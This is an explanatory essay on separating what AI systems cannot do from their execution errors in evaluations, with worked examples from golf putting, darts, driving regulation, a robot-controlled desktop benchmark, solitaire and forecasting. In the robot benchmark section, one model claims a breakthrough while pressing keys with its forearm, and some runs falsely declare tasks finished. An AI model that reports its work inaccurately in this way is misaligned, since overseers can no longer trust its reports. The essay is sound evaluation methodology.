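# Separating what an AI system cannot do from what it gets wrong in evaluations

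## What a failed attempt can and cannot show

In an evaluation, an AI system attempts a set of tasks, a grader (usually a program, sometimes a person or another AI model) marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the evaluators report the share that passed. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers publish for everyone to use. Most of the systems tested today are large language models, which produce text one fragment at a time, or agents, which are language models running in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The software normally picks each fragment partly at random, so the same system can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even when nothing has changed.

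A score is therefore harder to interpret than it looks, because every failed attempt counts as zero, whatever the cause. Some attempts fail because nobody could have completed the task under the test conditions. Others fail because the task is beyond this system, though perhaps not beyond another. The rest fail on tasks that the system can do, because something went wrong in that particular attempt.

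### Two systems that score 50%

Suppose two systems attempt the same 100 tasks and each passes 50. The first always passes those 50 and fails the rest, while the second has a 50% chance of passing any task. The scores from one run don't show this difference or the cause of any failure.

Running the test again distinguishes the two systems. The first gets the same result on every task each time. The second passes about 25 tasks in both runs, fails about 25 in both, and gets different results on the other 50 or so. Its total also varies between runs, with a standard deviation of 5 tasks. In general, if a system passes a task with probability p, two independent runs disagree on that task with probability 2p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half.

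Suppose one system always passes the same half of the tasks in a test, while a second has a 50% chance of passing each task on any attempt. With five attempts per task, and credit for a task if any attempt passes, the first system scores 50% and the second about 97%. If all five attempts have to pass, the first still scores 50% and the second about 3%. (Evaluators write the chance of at least one success in k attempts as pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed as pass^k.) A user who can recognise a right answer and is willing to retry can therefore complete nearly every task with the second system, but gains nothing by retrying the first. Someone who wants work done unattended can use the first system once they know which half it handles, but can't rely on the second for any task.

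Real systems fall somewhere between these two, and a single failure can't show where. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes such a failure as "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because the cause may be an unlucky sample, ambiguous wording or a program that misread the answer. It proposes grouping test items that share similar conditions and judging capability by the pattern across the group. This deals with luck, but it works less well when the whole group shares a defect. If the same broken program reads every answer, it will produce consistent failures that don't reflect the system's capability.

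### The three rates

Three rates make the distinction exact. The attainable success rate, A, is the highest success rate that any agent could reach on the task set, given its rules, information, time and scoring. The capability ceiling, C, is the highest rate that one particular system could reach under stated tools, budget and training. The observed success rate, S, is the share of attempts that actually pass; over many runs it settles at the single-run success rate, the average chance that one attempt succeeds. Then

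A ≥ C ≥ S.

The system is itself one of the agents that A covers, so C can't exceed A. And a system can't, on average, do better than its own best. (The "on average" matters. On a small test, a lucky run can put the observed S above C.)

Take 100 tasks, with A = 92%, C = 75% and S = 60%.

| Outcome | Calculation | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | S | 60 |
| Execution error | C − S = 75 − 60 | 15 |
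| Capability limit | A − C = 92 − 75 | 17 |
| Unattainable | 100 − A = 100 − 92 | 8 |

The 8 unattainable points might come from tasks that need a file nobody supplied, or from tasks with a faulty answer key or grader, which can fail a correct solution. The 17 are capability limits, meaning failures that the system would not avoid under the stated conditions, however often it tried. The system can complete the other 75 tasks and succeeds on 60 of them (80%). The remaining 15 failures are execution errors. Counting all 40 failures as capability limits would overstate the number of limits by 23.

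In the simple case, where each task is either possible or impossible, the 8 and the 17 are the same tasks on every run, but the 15 can vary. A, C and S don't show how those 15 failures are spread across tasks. The system might have an 80% chance of success on each of its 75 tasks, or it might always succeed on 45 and have a 50% chance on the other 30. Both scenarios give 60 successes on average. Retrying every failed task once would recover an average of 12 tasks in the first scenario and 7.5 in the second.

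### Ceilings depend on conditions

A and C have values only under stated conditions, and changing the conditions can move a failure from one class to another. The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) discuss several cases in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, including a dispute about analogies between strings of letters, where the model sees how one string changes and has to change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell found that models do worse when the puzzle uses a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lack a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Both camps can be right about the scores, because the ceiling C is low without the interpreter and may be a good deal higher with it. They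 disagree about which of these two ceilings bears on analogy.

The amount of computation a model is allowed can also determine whether it succeeds. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can cap how much. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a model can fail a problem under a low cap and solve the same problem under a higher one. They also describe an experimental model that repeats an internal computation as many times as the experimenter allows before it answers. In the test sentence, someone putting glow sticks into mason jars had to get larger jars because something was "too big", and the model had to identify what. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the early failure is no evidence of inability. That is right if the question is what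 the model could ever do, but for someone who will only ever run it with that little computation, the failure is good evidence of a capability limit at that level.

Missing information tends to lower A instead. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes tasks whose instructions leave out a file path that the grader assumes. An agent can pass only by guessing the path, and adding one line to the instructions makes the task attainable. The paper also describes serving software that silently cuts off prompts that are too long, so the model never receives the question. That failure is harder to classify. It is a capability limit if the harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and runs its attempts) counts as part of the system, but it makes the task unattainable if the harness counts as part of the test. A sensible convention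 is to treat as part of the system whatever stays fixed whenever anyone uses it, but other conventions are possible, so evaluators need to say which one they chose.

Tighter conditions can turn occasional failures into consistent ones. If evaluators halve the time limit, a system may never finish a task that it used to finish four times in five.

### Competence, slips and trying

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, which is what they know of the language, from their performance, which is what they do with that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but misspoke. People also lose track of sentences with several nested clauses because their working memory is limited, even though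 they know the grammar. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks knowledge of the language.

Firestone proposes three rules for comparing people and machines fairly: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each the version of the task that suits it. An example of the second rule involves images that look like meaningless noise, which image classifiers confidently labelled "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". These answers are less strange given that the classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "noise". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

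Fair testing can also confirm a limit. Researchers once wondered whether chimpanzees fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so they raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone compares this with a study by Kim and colleagues, who trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance, and neither poor visual acuity, a restricted list of answers nor a badly matched task could explain the failure. That result is years old and concerns networks of a particular design, trained in a particular way. The reasoning still applies, because a failure is stronger evidence of a limit once the tester has ruled out other explanations.

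Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction for language models and argue that it runs in both directions, just as a student can pass a test by cheating or fail it out of anxiety despite being competent. In their view, researchers constantly consider that a language model might succeed without competence, but hardly ever that it might fail despite having it. They cite Hu and Frank, who asked a model which of two sentences was better English and also compared the probabilities it assigned to each. Comparing the probabilities often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, which a model can fail even when it tracks the grammar well enough. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites both this finding and Firestone's distinction in its recommendations for testing AI.

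Competence in this sense is broader than the ceiling C, because it includes what a system could do under ideal conditions, while C is defined for the conditions as they are. For example, a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) can develop a general method for the sums while leftover memorised answers still interfere with its output. Millière and Rathkopf would credit this network with a latent competence. But if it gets the same sum wrong on every attempt, the failure is a capability limit until further training removes the interference.

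The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason, who studied human error, drew a different line. In a slip, a person has the right plan and carries out the wrong action, like pouring orange juice on the cereal. In a mistake, the action goes as intended and the plan was wrong. It is tempting to match slips with execution errors and mistakes with capability limits, but the match fails in both directions. An agent may choose a bad plan on one run and a good one on the next, which makes the bad plan an execution error. It may also garble the same long identifier on every run, and then what looks like a slip is a capability limit. (Statisticians use "slip" in yet another sense, for the chance that a test-taker who is able to do an item still fails it.)

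An error is a slip only if the model was trying to get the answer right, and with a language model that needs checking. Philosophers have long analysed being able to do something as meaning that one would do it if one tried. This analysis applies to a model if "trying" means only that the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task. A model then has a capability if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". One test for trying is to vary the question and check that the model's answer changes when the correct answer does, but not when only the wording changes. A model told to reply "75" to everything will answer 48 + 27 correctly, but it will also reply "75" to 49 + 27, so its success is no evidence that it can add.

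Whether a model tried also matters when it fails. Developers train models to decline requests for malicious software, and a model that declines every such request scores zero on a test of writing it without having tried. A different prompt may bring out the ability immediately. The conditional account, on which a model is able to do something if it would succeed when it tried, works less well for a model that no prompt could induce to try. The conditional might still be true of that model, yet "able" seems the wrong word. Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by counting refusals separately from failed attempts.

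### Whether carefulness is an ability

The discussion so far treats being able to do a task and doing it reliably as different things, but one can object that they are the same. If a surgeon knows every step of an operation but botches one in five, we wouldn't call her capable but unlucky. We would say she lacks an ability, such as care. On this view, the 15 execution errors in the example are as much a limit of the system as the 17.

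*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the chance that a model solves them within a computing budget. For some tasks, the chance is so close to zero that success is practically impossible. For others, it is above a threshold for reliable solution, and the rest form an unstable band in between. The paper counts only tasks above the threshold as part of the model's stable capability, which excludes lucky guesses.

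The objection exposes a weakness in the strict definition of C. A program that picks at random among four options will eventually answer every multiple-choice question correctly, so "however often it tried" would give it a ceiling of 100%. A usable ceiling needs a stated number of attempts or a minimum chance of success, plus some way to exclude guessing. Wherever the evaluator sets the threshold, some tasks will move between what the system can and cannot do.

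The usual reply is that reliability is an ability, but one that should be measured separately. El Filali and Bedar take an agent that rebooks a flight successfully 70% of the time. They measure its capability by its chance of at least one success in three attempts, which is about 97%, and its reliability by its chance of three successes in a row, which is 34.3%. The argument for keeping both numbers is that a second attempt, or a check on the result, can fix many execution errors but not capability limits. The distinction seems pedantic in the surgeon's case because she can't operate again, whereas a program that writes code against a good suite of tests can retry many times. The reply is therefore convincing where retrying is easy and someone can recognise a success, and much weaker elsewhere. It also weakens as tasks get longer, because a small chance of error at each step can leave almost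 no chance of reaching the end.

### Who needs which rate

A risk assessor wants to know the most a model can do. El Filali and Bedar quote version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the AI company Anthropic's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, which describes evaluations as tests to "provide early warning when a model is approaching a capability threshold". A low success rate per attempt offers little reassurance, because if a model produces a working attack in 2% of attempts, somebody who can run it a thousand times and test each result will almost certainly get one. The assessor's worst error is to mistake an execution error, or a failure that a better prompt would have prevented, for a limit on what the model can do.

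A user who hands over a task once and acts on the result wants to know S, measured with the tools, prompts and time limits that the user will have. A ceiling of 75% is little help to someone who can't tell the good attempts from the bad. Developers are often less interested in the absolute score. El Filali and Bedar note that when a team changes its training recipe, it matters more whether the score has suddenly dropped.

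A forecaster needs to know the gaps between these scores. The system in the example could climb from 60% to 75% just by becoming more consistent. Going from 75% towards 92% would require different tools, a larger budget or more training. The last 8 points will stay out of reach however good AI becomes, unless someone repairs the tasks or changes the rules. A curve that flattens out at 92% therefore suggests that the test can't measure further progress, but it is easy to misread as a sign that progress has stopped. The sizes of the gaps are a poor guide to which will close first, because they reflect the number of tasks and not their difficulty. The 17 points between 75% and 92% may come from seventeen separate hard problems or from one missing tool.

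## Calculating the best achievable result in physical tasks

For some physical tasks, a researcher can calculate the best achievable success rate before anyone attempts them. The calculation uses the task's tolerance, which is how far an action can stray and still succeed, and the agent's typical error. The chance of success then follows from geometry and basic probability. The tolerance is usually easy to measure, but the error is harder, and people can disagree about whose error should count.

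### A 10-foot putt

In golf the calculation fits on one line. Gelman and Nolan (2002), in *A Probability Model for Golf Putting*, combined trigonometry with the normal distribution (the bell curve) to get the probability P that a golfer holes a putt:

P = 2Φ(arcsin((R − r)/x)/σ) − 1

Here x is the distance from the ball to the hole, R is the hole's radius and r is the ball's radius. In the model, a putt drops if the centre of the ball passes within R − r of the centre of the hole, so the ball can start at an angle of up to arcsin((R − r)/x) to either side of the perfect line. The golfer aims straight, but many small disturbances turn the ball slightly left or right, and σ is the standard deviation of the resulting angle. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, so 2Φ(z) − 1 is the share within z standard deviations of the mean.

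A golf hole is 4.25 inches across and a ball is 1.68 inches across, so the difference between their radii, R − r, is 2.125 − 0.84 = 1.285 inches. From 10 feet, or 120 inches, a putt can be off by up to arcsin(1.285/120) = 0.61° on either side and still go in. If the golfer's angular error has a standard deviation σ of 1.5°, that margin is 0.61/1.5 = 0.41 standard deviations. Φ(0.41) is 0.659, so the probability of holing the putt is P = 2Φ(0.41) − 1, or about 32%. The same golfer holes 59% of putts from 5 feet and 16% from 20 feet. Halving σ raises P by almost exactly as much as halving the distance.

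The 32% is a maximum only for golfers with that σ. If σ were zero, the formula would give 100% from any distance, so nothing about the hole or the ball makes a 10-foot putt impossible. Each of the 68 misses in 100 is an execution error, because the same golfer could hole the same putt on another attempt. But the golfer can't reduce these errors by changing aim, because straight at the hole is already the best aim. The golfer will keep missing 68 putts in 100 until practice or a better putter reduces σ.

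The formula can't supply σ, and a poor estimate of it can make a calculated ceiling badly wrong. A case study in the documentation of Stan, a programming language for statistical models, estimates σ from the results of professional golfers and gets 1.53°. With this one number, the formula fits the results much better than a standard statistical curve with two adjustable numbers. Gelman and Vehtari (2019), in *Model building and expansion*, then compare the fitted formula with a larger and newer set of professional putts. The newer players did far better from close range, holing 64,740 of 73,855 putts (88%) from just under 4 feet, where the formula with the old σ gives 69%. Gelman and Vehtari suggest that the old distances may have been only approximate, or that golfers have improved. An evaluator who had published 69% as the best that professionals could do would have been 19 points too low,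 even though the geometry was correct.

But from beyond 20 feet, the players holed fewer putts than the formula predicted. The formula ignores how hard the golfer hits the ball. Mark Broadie, a business school professor who plays golf, added the condition that the ball must have enough speed to reach the hole but not enough to run more than 3 feet past it. His model assumes the golfer tries to hit the ball 1 foot past the hole, with a distance error proportional to the length of the shot. Fitting this version to the newer data gives an angular σ of about 1.0° and a distance error of about 8%. Some misses that the old model counted as angle errors now count as distance errors. For a 10-foot putt, the modeled golfer gets the angle right 45% of the time, the distance right 86% of the time, and both right 39% of the time. For a 50-foot putt, the revised model predicts a success rate of about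 3%, compared with 6% in the old model.

The Stan case study raises the question of why the golfer should aim 1 foot past the hole, when the middle of the acceptable range is 1.5 feet. By Broadie's formula, aiming 1.5 feet past would raise the chance of making a 10-foot putt to about 41%. The golfer may have a good reason not to, since hitting too hard may be riskier than hitting too softly. But when the golfer can choose where to aim, the best achievable rate depends on that choice as well as on the noise, so a low score could come from either.

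### Where a dart player should aim

In darts the choice of aim matters much more. Take a simplified board with a strip 20 mm wide that is worth 60 points and, well away from it, a strip 100 mm wide that is worth 25. Everything else scores 3. Suppose that only sideways error matters and that it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. These are the average scores for a player who aims at the middle of each strip:

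| Player's σ | Aiming at the 60 | Aiming at the 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 mm | 57.4 | 25.0 |
| 20 mm | 24.8 | 24.7 |
| 25 mm | 20.7 | 24.0 |
| 40 mm | 14.3 | 20.4 |

A steady darts player does best by aiming at the 60. When the standard deviation of a player's throws (σ) is about 20 mm, aiming at the 60 and aiming at the 25 give the same average score, and at any larger σ the 25 is the better target. At a σ of 25 mm, for example, aiming at the 60 would lower the player's average by 3.3 points a throw. Choosing the 25 is then the best option available, though someone who knows only that 60 is the top score would attribute it to poor judgement.

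An observer normally sees where the dart lands and not where the player aimed, so both the judgement and the steadiness have to come from the same throws. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, set this up as two unknowns. Execution skill is the spread of the noise, σ. Decision-making skill is a number λ that measures how reliably the player picks good targets. Let V(t, σ) be the average score from aiming at target t with noise σ. The player then chooses t with a probability proportional to e^(λV(t, σ)). When λ is zero, every target is equally likely, and as λ grows, the player picks the best target more and more often. Noise then moves the dart from t to the place x where it lands. Since the target is unknown, the probability of seeing a dart at x adds up every target that could have led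 to it:

P(x | σ, λ) = Σ P(t | σ, λ) · f(x | t, σ)

where the sum runs over all targets and f is the probability density of the noise around t. Note that σ appears in both factors, because the player's noise affects which targets are worth choosing as well as where the dart goes.

Nieves-Rivera and Archibald estimate σ and λ by starting with 1,000 guesses at the pair. After each throw, their program multiplies the weight of each guess by the probability, under that guess, of the dart landing where it did. The estimate is the weighted average of the guesses. Occasionally, the program drops most of the unlikely guesses, copies the likely ones and shifts the copies slightly, so that the estimate can change as a player gets tired.

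An older method shows why both unknowns are necessary. It compared a player's average score with the scores that perfectly rational players of various accuracies would get, so it had to attribute every lost point to inaccurate throwing. On the simplified board, a player with a σ of 25 mm who always aims at the 60 averages 20.7 points. A player who always chose the better target would average that little only with a σ of about 39 mm. The old method would therefore report that the player throws much less accurately than they do, and a coach who relied on it would prescribe throwing practice when the player needs to change targets.

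To test the newer method, Nieves-Rivera and Archibald simulated dart players with known σ and λ on boards with shuffled scores. Some players always chose the best target for their accuracy, some occasionally aimed at random, and some deliberately chose a target far from the best one with a worse average score. They compared the method with an earlier estimator, JEEDS, which also separates the two skills but assumes that a player scatters equally in every direction. They measured error by the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when the estimated scatter matches the true one. After 100 throws, the newer method's average error was between 1 and 2 for every type of player, while that of JEEDS was close to 9 for players who always chose the best target and between 12 and 15 for the others. Most of this difference came from players with lopsided scatter. For the 14% whose scatter was nearly round,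 both methods ended below 2. Both methods did poorly on players whose accuracy drifted gradually, and the newer method's error was above 5 and still rising at the end.

Estimates for real players are harder to check because nobody knows their true scatter. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald ran both estimators on fastballs that six Major League pitchers threw in 2021, to estimate how often each would hit the strike zone if he aimed at the middle of it. For Jacob deGrom, one of the most accurate pitchers by the usual statistics, the new method gives 98% and JEEDS gives 54%. For Tucker Davidson, who walked about seven times as many batters per inning as Chris Martin, the new method gives 95%, slightly more than it gives for Martin. Davidson may have had a steady arm and chosen poor targets. The model's assumptions about what pitchers are trying to do may also be wrong, since it needs a value for every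 location to work out which targets are good. There is no way to tell which explanation is right from the pitches alone, without a record of where he was aiming.

The same separation applies to billiards, which researchers study with computer programs as players. A billiards shot has five dimensions, each with its own scale of error, so the estimator has to find at least five numbers for the noise alone. The method also assumes that players know how accurate they are. It will therefore rate a darts player who aims at the triple 20 because he overestimates his accuracy as a poor decision-maker, even though his choice would be right if he were as accurate as he believes.

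### Which collisions a driver could have prevented

In traffic, time is the main constraint, so calculating the best achievable result has to include how quickly the agent reacts. UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, governs automated systems that keep a car in its lane and do all of the driving for part of a trip. It forbids these systems from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) point out that the regulation doesn't quantify either term. For "preventable", however, the regulation does provide a procedure: simulate a skilled and attentive human driver in the same situation. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the automated system has to avoid it too.

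The result then depends on how good the simulated driver is. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) describes two driver models based on the regulation. Both respond to the time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed course or speed. The regulation's "careful and competent" driver responds when this time falls below 2 seconds. It starts braking after a delay of 0.6 seconds, and its deceleration increases at 12.65 m/s³ for another 0.6 seconds until it reaches a maximum of 7.59 m/s². The other model, Reg157, comes from a separate paragraph of the regulation. Its threshold varies with speed, and it brakes after a shorter delay (0.35 seconds) but less hard (6 m/s²).

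Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a motorway when another car, going at a steady 20 m/s, moves into its lane 13 metres ahead. The gap closes at 10 m/s, so the cars will collide in 1.3 seconds if the car behind doesn't brake. To avoid a collision, it must slow by 10 m/s before the gap closes. Assume that both simulated drivers begin to react as the other car enters the lane.

The Reg157 driver closes 3.5 metres during its 0.35 seconds of delay. Braking at 6 m/s² to remove the closing speed of 10 m/s takes another 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 metres. The driver needs 11.8 metres in all and stops closing with about a metre to spare. The careful and competent driver needs 15.4 metres, made up of 6.0 metres before it brakes, 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and 3.9 metres at full braking, so it hits the other car at a relative speed of roughly 20 km/h. (This leaves out the slight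 slowing when the driver lifts a foot off the accelerator, which doesn't change the outcome.) An automated car that had this collision would therefore fail the test under the Reg157 model, where the collision is preventable, and pass under the careful and competent driver model, where it isn't.

de Gelder and Op den Camp found the same kind of disagreement on a large scale. They took 362 real cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways and simulated each one ten times, with the car behind starting between 2 seconds and 0.2 seconds from the car in front. They had to tighten the gaps because the original recordings contained no collisions or near-collisions. They did the same with 482 cases in which the car ahead braked hard. Besides the two drivers above, they tested one based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for keeping safe distances, and a "fuzzy" model that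 can start braking early and gently.

| Driver model | Collisions in 3,620 cut-ins | Collisions in 4,820 cases of the car ahead braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reg157 | 349 (9.6%) | 2,202 (45.7%) |
| Careful and competent | 538 (14.9%) | 1,303 (27.0%) |
| RSS | 266 (7.3%) | 6 (0.1%) |
| Fuzzy | 387 (10.7%) | 15 (0.3%) |

An evaluator who used these driver models as the standard could set the best achievable result on the cut-ins anywhere from 85% to 93%. When the car ahead braked, the range was much wider. The Reg157 driver and the careful and competent driver do not account for the other car slowing down, so they start to brake too late. All four models are meant to represent a skilled and attentive human, and de Gelder and Op den Camp did not try to establish which model does so best.

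The way the simulation describes the traffic also affects the result. Regulation 157 reduces each scenario to a few numbers, such as the two cars' speeds at the start. de Gelder and Op den Camp compared these simplified scenarios with the full recordings and found that they often produced a different result. For instance, if the simplified version treats a lane change as instantaneous, the driver behind has less time to react, and many harmless cut-ins appear critical.

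In their 2023 paper, de Gelder and Op den Camp also estimate the probability that a skilled driver would avoid the collision, rather than classifying each scenario as preventable or not. They run the same scenario repeatedly with random variation, because a human driver might react a little sooner or later on different occasions. Someone still has to decide how high the probability must be for a crash in that scenario to count against an automated car. If the skilled driver avoids the collision 70% of the time, it isn't obvious whether one crash should count. However, averaging these probabilities over the scenarios that a car is likely to meet gives an expected success rate for the reference driver, as the putting formula does for a golfer.

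The self-driving company Waymo has a model of a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". This driver is sober and watching the danger, so it is a more demanding comparison than the average motorist, but it still has a human's reaction time. In 2022, Kusano and colleagues compared how well Waymo's system and NIEON avoided collisions.

A human reference sets the standard of care that the public can reasonably demand of a driver, which can be well short of what is physically possible. In the cut-in above, a car that braked at the full 7.59 m/s² with no delay would need only 6.6 metres. Between 6.6 and 11.8 metres, a collision is unpreventable for both human models, but a machine with fast enough sensors and brakes could avoid it, and one that also steered might need even less room. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations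 of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, note that the regulation expects automated systems to prevent some of the collisions that a competent human could not. The regulation also defines unreasonable risk as risk greater than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. An evaluator who used the human reference as the attainable success rate could find a system scoring above the supposed maximum. This is not a problem for a regulator, but in an analysis of failures it would excuse crashes that the machine should have avoided.

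### The same desktop tasks through a robot

Most physical work has no formula for success and no official reference driver. An evaluator can instead test a system on the same tasks with and without the physical part and measure how far the score falls. *ROSWORLD* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 40 office tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an AI model uses a real computer desktop to do things such as edit documents and change settings. Five models first did the tasks in the usual way, by looking at screenshots and sending keystrokes and mouse movements through software. They then repeated the tasks by controlling a simulated robot at a simulated desk. The robot's keyboard and mouse operated a live desktop, and the models could see the screen only through two cameras. OSWorld's graders scored both sets of results.

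The robot came in two versions. One was a single arm with a rigid probe that can press one key at a time. The other had two arms with dexterous hands, which can hold one key down while pressing another. On the ordinary desktop, the five models completed between 31 and 39 of the 40 tasks, with GPT-6 Astra at 39. Through the robot they completed these:

| Model | With the probe | With the hands |
| --- | --- | --- |
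| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | 0 |

Together the models succeeded in 185 of 200 attempts on the desktop, against 49 with the probe and 47 with the hands. The desktop total is weak evidence about computer use in general, because Ma and colleagues deliberately picked tasks that leading models already do well.

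That choice does make the drop easier to interpret. The goals, graders and limit of 100 decisions were the same in both conditions, so the drop can't be due to misunderstood instructions or a faulty answer key. The models also didn't fail because they had no idea how to do the work. Of the 96 successes through the robot, 95 were on tasks the same model also completed on the desktop. Ma and colleagues compared the records step by step and found that, among runs that got as far as the desktop method, about two-thirds kept to it with the probe and about three-quarters with the hands.

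The models kept to it with different inputs, though. Mouse actions made up 43% of their inputs on the desktop, but only about 5% with the probe and 6% with the hands. Most often, they replaced a mouse click with keystrokes, much like the wild dart player who aims for the wide strip. Software can place the pointer exactly, but a robot first has to find the mouse, which makes clicking a poor choice for it. An evaluator who marked the robot run against the desktop run move by move would count a sensible change of plan as a mistake.

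Most of the problems occurred at the keyboard. A key registers once it has travelled 2 mm, and in one run the probe rested on the right key but pushed it only 1.4 mm. For the two GPT models, 27–32% of attempted presses produced no input, compared with 40–70% for the other models. In most of the failed presses with the probe, the tip touched nothing. When Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash used the probe, 29–34% of the keys they pressed were hit by the arm or the probe's shaft instead of the tip. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash pressed keys 35 times with the robot's forearm while reporting a breakthrough in controlling the arm.

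However, the drop can't be attributed to clumsiness alone, because several things changed at once. The model had to read the screen at an angle, and sometimes past the robot's own arm, so part of the loss may come from missing information. It also had to work out where its hand was, plan the movement and notice when a press had failed. The probe ruled out key combinations, which are routine on a desktop. Some runs failed for reasons that have little to do with movement. Of the 304 failures, the model gave up in 28, ran out of room for its reasoning or refused on safety grounds in 22, and wrongly declared the task finished in 15, often because it had made the change on screen but never saved it.

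The limit of 100 decisions was also more restrictive for the robot than for the desktop. Every task GPT-6 Astra completed on the desktop took at most 18 decisions, while those it completed through the robot took a median of 33. Of the 304 failures, 239 ran out of decisions. A higher limit might turn some of these into successes, but probably not many. Between the 80th decision and the 100th, GPT-6 Astra completed only two more tasks with each version of the robot, and in 217 of the 239 runs the model completed no further step of its desktop method during the last 20 decisions.

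The scores also cannot separate capability limits from execution errors, because each model tried each task only once with each version of the robot. GPT-6 Astra completed eight tasks only with the hands and three only with the probe. Those three tasks may suit a probe, or the results may be luck. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 11 tasks with the probe but only 3 with the hands. That drop is harder to attribute to chance, and it shows that a more dexterous body can make a system less successful if the system controls it badly.

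The calculation for the golf putt would help here, but one of its two numbers is missing. The tolerance is known, since the simulation fixes the size of each key and how far it has to travel. The missing number is the robot's own error, which the scores combine with the model's errors in judging where the tip is. Ma and colleagues could measure the robot's error by running the same arm from a script given the exact position of every key. If the script almost never missed, the model's errors would account for nearly all the missed presses.

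The results so far give only a lower bound on what is attainable. Of the 40 tasks, 25 were completed by at least one model with the probe, 29 with the hands, and 32 with one or the other. Ma and colleagues checked beforehand that all 40 were solvable in their set-up, so a better system could probably complete the eight that none of the five models has yet completed through the robot.

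## Calculating the best achievable result in non-physical tasks

Three things can limit the best achievable success rate on puzzles, proofs, programs and forecasts. The task may have no solution, the agent may lack the information that determines the answer, or the budget may be too small for any agent to produce the answer. The putting formula and the driver models don't apply to these tasks because they involve no aiming error or braking distance. Researchers can sometimes calculate the limits exactly for games and puzzles, but rarely for ordinary work.

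### Whether a solution exists

In Klondike, the card game in Windows Solitaire, the player tries to build all 52 cards into four piles, one for each suit, in order from ace to king. Some deals are impossible to win, and for a long time nobody knew how many. *The Winnability of Klondike Solitaire and Many Other Patience Games* (Blake and Gent, 2019) estimates that 81.945% of random deals are winnable, give or take 0.084 percentage points. The estimate comes from Solvitaire, a program that searches through possible sequences of moves for one that wins. About 18 deals in 100 therefore cannot be won, so if a player wins 60 of 100 typical deals, only about 22 of the 40 losses were avoidable.

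Once someone has won a deal, it is easy to show that the deal is winnable, because anyone can replay the moves. To show that a deal is unwinnable, a program has to rule out every line of play, and its shortcuts must never skip a winning line. Blake and Gent proved that two of Solvitaire's shortcuts are safe, and they found bugs in earlier programs for the games Klondike and Canfield. Their experiments on dozens of games took about 30 years of processor time.

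Without such a search, even experts can be badly wrong. In 1980 the games writer David Parlett described the game Canister as having "odds in favour", but Blake and Gent found that only slightly more than one deal in a million is winnable. Small rule changes can also affect how many deals are winnable. In standard Klondike, the player draws three cards at a time from the stock. Drawing one at a time raises the winnable share to 90.5%, and drawing seven lowers it to 23.8%.

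These figures assume that the player knows where every card is from the start, but in an ordinary game 21 of the cards on the table begin face down. Suppose two equally common deals look identical up to a certain move, when the player can win one only by moving the left pile and the other only by moving the right. Blake and Gent's method counts both deals as winnable, but a player who can't tell them apart has to guess and will win only half the time. The ceiling for ordinary Klondike is therefore below 82%, though how far below depends on how often such choices arise. An unlimited undo button removes the difference, because the player can look at a hidden card, go back and choose again. If an evaluator gives an undo button to one system but not another, the two systems have different ceilings.

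### Whether the information determines the answer

When the available information doesn't settle the answer, even a perfect reasoner will sometimes be wrong. Statisticians call the lowest possible error rate the Bayes error. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the answer is y, given the information x. The best strategy is always to choose the most probable answer, so

Bayes error = 1 − E[max P(y | x)]

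where the maximum runs over the possible answers y, and E is the average over the information x that the agent might receive.

Forecasting is the clearest case. Suppose that half the questions on a test concern events with a 90% chance of happening, given everything anyone could know that day, and the other half concern events with a 60% chance. The best forecaster answers yes every time and is right on 75% of the questions on average. There is also a limit when forecasters give probabilities instead of yes or no. Many forecasting tests use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. For an event with a 70% chance, the best possible forecast is 70%, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecaster who does much better than that over many such events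 probably had information that the calculation left out, such as a leaked result.

If a programming task doesn't say whether to sort a list in ascending or descending order, and its tests accept only one, an agent with no other clue can pass at most half the time. A well-posed mathematics question, by contrast, has only one correct answer, so the Bayes error is zero, barring mistakes in the answer key.

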